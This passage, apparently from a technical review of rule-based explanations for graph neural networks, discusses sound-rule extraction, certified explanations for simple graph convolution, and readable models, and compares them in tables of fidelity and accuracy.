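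Averaging messages can dilute the effect of any one neighbour. Suppose the rule "anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor" is sound, and consider a person who advises one graduate student and 999 people with no labels. The rule still applies, so the network must predict "professor", but the average message is almost the same as if nobody had a label. This difference vanishes as the number of unlabelled people grows, so the network must also predict "professor" for someone who advises a single unlabelled person. The simpler rule "anyone who advises someone is a professor" is therefore sound too.

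One small graph is enough to check a simple rule. It contains a node with exactly the labels in the condition and one unlabelled neighbour, joined to it by each relation in the condition. If the network makes the prediction on this graph, it will do so wherever the condition holds, because additional labels or neighbours cannot lower the score.

They checked 383,670 candidate rules on LUBM, a dataset about universities. The networks had an average test accuracy of 91.5%, yet some of their sound rules were absurd, such as the rule that everything is a publication. LUBM networks had an average of two rules that assign a label to every node unconditionally, compared with 29 on the FB237v1 benchmark.

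The restriction on the weights made the proof possible, but it probably also contributed to the flaw that the proof exposed in the rule about publications. In LUBM, publications have no incoming edges, so the network has no positive evidence to recognize them by. An ordinary network could learn that an incoming edge is evidence against a node being a publication, but a network without negative weights cannot. If it labels a node without incoming edges as a publication, it must label every other node as one too.

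High accuracy also did not guarantee that the rule behind the data was sound. On WN-sym, which its creators enriched using rules about symmetric relations, the restricted networks reached 100% test accuracy but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules. The dilution argument shows that the symmetry rules themselves cannot be sound for these networks. Morris and Horrocks report that earlier work using sums instead of means found all of those rules to be sound.

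For any single prediction, a sound rule can always be constructed by describing the node's whole neighbourhood, including the maximum number of neighbours. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average, so they are closer to descriptions of individual cases than to general rules. The simple rules covered, on average, all but 22 of 1,990 correct positive predictions. Some networks of this kind compare numbers of neighbours, so no list of first-order rules can describe them completely.

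### Certified explanations for a linear network

Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, obtain a different guarantee for simple graph convolution (SGC). An SGC mixes each node's features with its neighbours' features a fixed number of times, then applies a linear classifier, with no nonlinear steps between layers. So in a citation network, where nodes are papers and features are words, each word in a paper or its neighbours adds a fixed amount to each class's score.

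For each node, the method finds a set of words that is enough to fix the prediction, and from which no word can be dropped. Suppose that four words contribute the following amounts to the predicted class's lead over its only rival:

| Word | Contribution |
|---|---|
| neural | +0.9 |
| network | +0.5 |
| data | +0.2 |
| gene | −0.3 |

The lead is 1.3. The method tests a set of words in the worst case, removing the other words that help the predicted class and keeping those that count against it. "Neural" alone passes because 0.9 − 0.3 is positive, and "network" alone passes because 0.5 − 0.3 is positive. Both answers are certified, though they share no words. The method tries to drop words one at a time, so the order determines which answer it returns.

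The guarantee requires a linear network, yes-or-no features and a fixed graph. It covers only the removal of words that are present, although Cavalcante and Rocha in places describe the prediction as fixed however the remaining features are set. Adding a word or citation could still change the class.

Their global rules have no guarantee. The rules come from a decision tree trained to predict the network's class from which words appear in each node's explanation and how many steps those words are from the node.

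| Dataset | Accuracy of the SGC | Fidelity (rules), Cavalcante and Rocha | Fidelity (rules), LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 100% (6) | 100% (4) |
| Cora | 74.4% | 90.7% (77) | 78.6% (318) |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | 83.5% (72) | 76.6% (445) |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 99.9% (31) | 69.7% (153) |

The comparison is partly circular. The method needs the network's prediction to compute an explanation, and the decision tree then predicts the class from that explanation. With two classes, the explanation never contains a word that counts against the predicted class. If a paper contains both "neural" and "gene", the presence of one of them in the explanation can reveal the predicted class. Someone with only the paper's words and citations would have to run the network before applying these rules. The largest gain also comes from PubMed, where the SGC's accuracy of 99.9% is suspiciously high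 compared with its accuracy on the other two citation networks.

### Plain language and models that are readable from the start

GnnXemplar, a method from 2025, writes its rules in natural language instead of logical notation. These rules are easier to read but can be vague about which graphs they cover. Measuring a rule's fidelity requires turning it into a precise test, and different tests could give different scores.

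Another option is to train a model that is readable from the start, as in SymGraph and Dual-Channel GNNs. If the readable rule is the whole model, it doesn't need to be checked against a separate network, and the remaining question is how much accuracy it loses.

Armgaan and colleagues report the accuracy of both GraphTrail's formulas and the trained networks against the true labels. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when a short formula replaces a trained network.

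| Dataset | Network | GraphTrail's formula |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| NCI1 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The formula is 10 to 12 percentage points less accurate in each case. GraphTrail fits its formula to the network's predictions instead of the labels, so a model trained to be readable could be more accurate.

A milder option keeps the neural network but restricts it so that people can prove rules about it. Morris and Horrocks compared ordinary mean-aggregation networks with networks that have no negative weights.

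| Dataset | Ordinary network | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% |

The restriction lowered accuracy the most on WN-hier_nmhier, whose creators generated some facts with rules containing "not". It improved accuracy on the last three datasets, perhaps by reducing overfitting.

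A readable component is not enough to show what rule a model has learned if a neural network still operates alongside it, as in the self-explainable networks that used a green or violet node as a code for the class.
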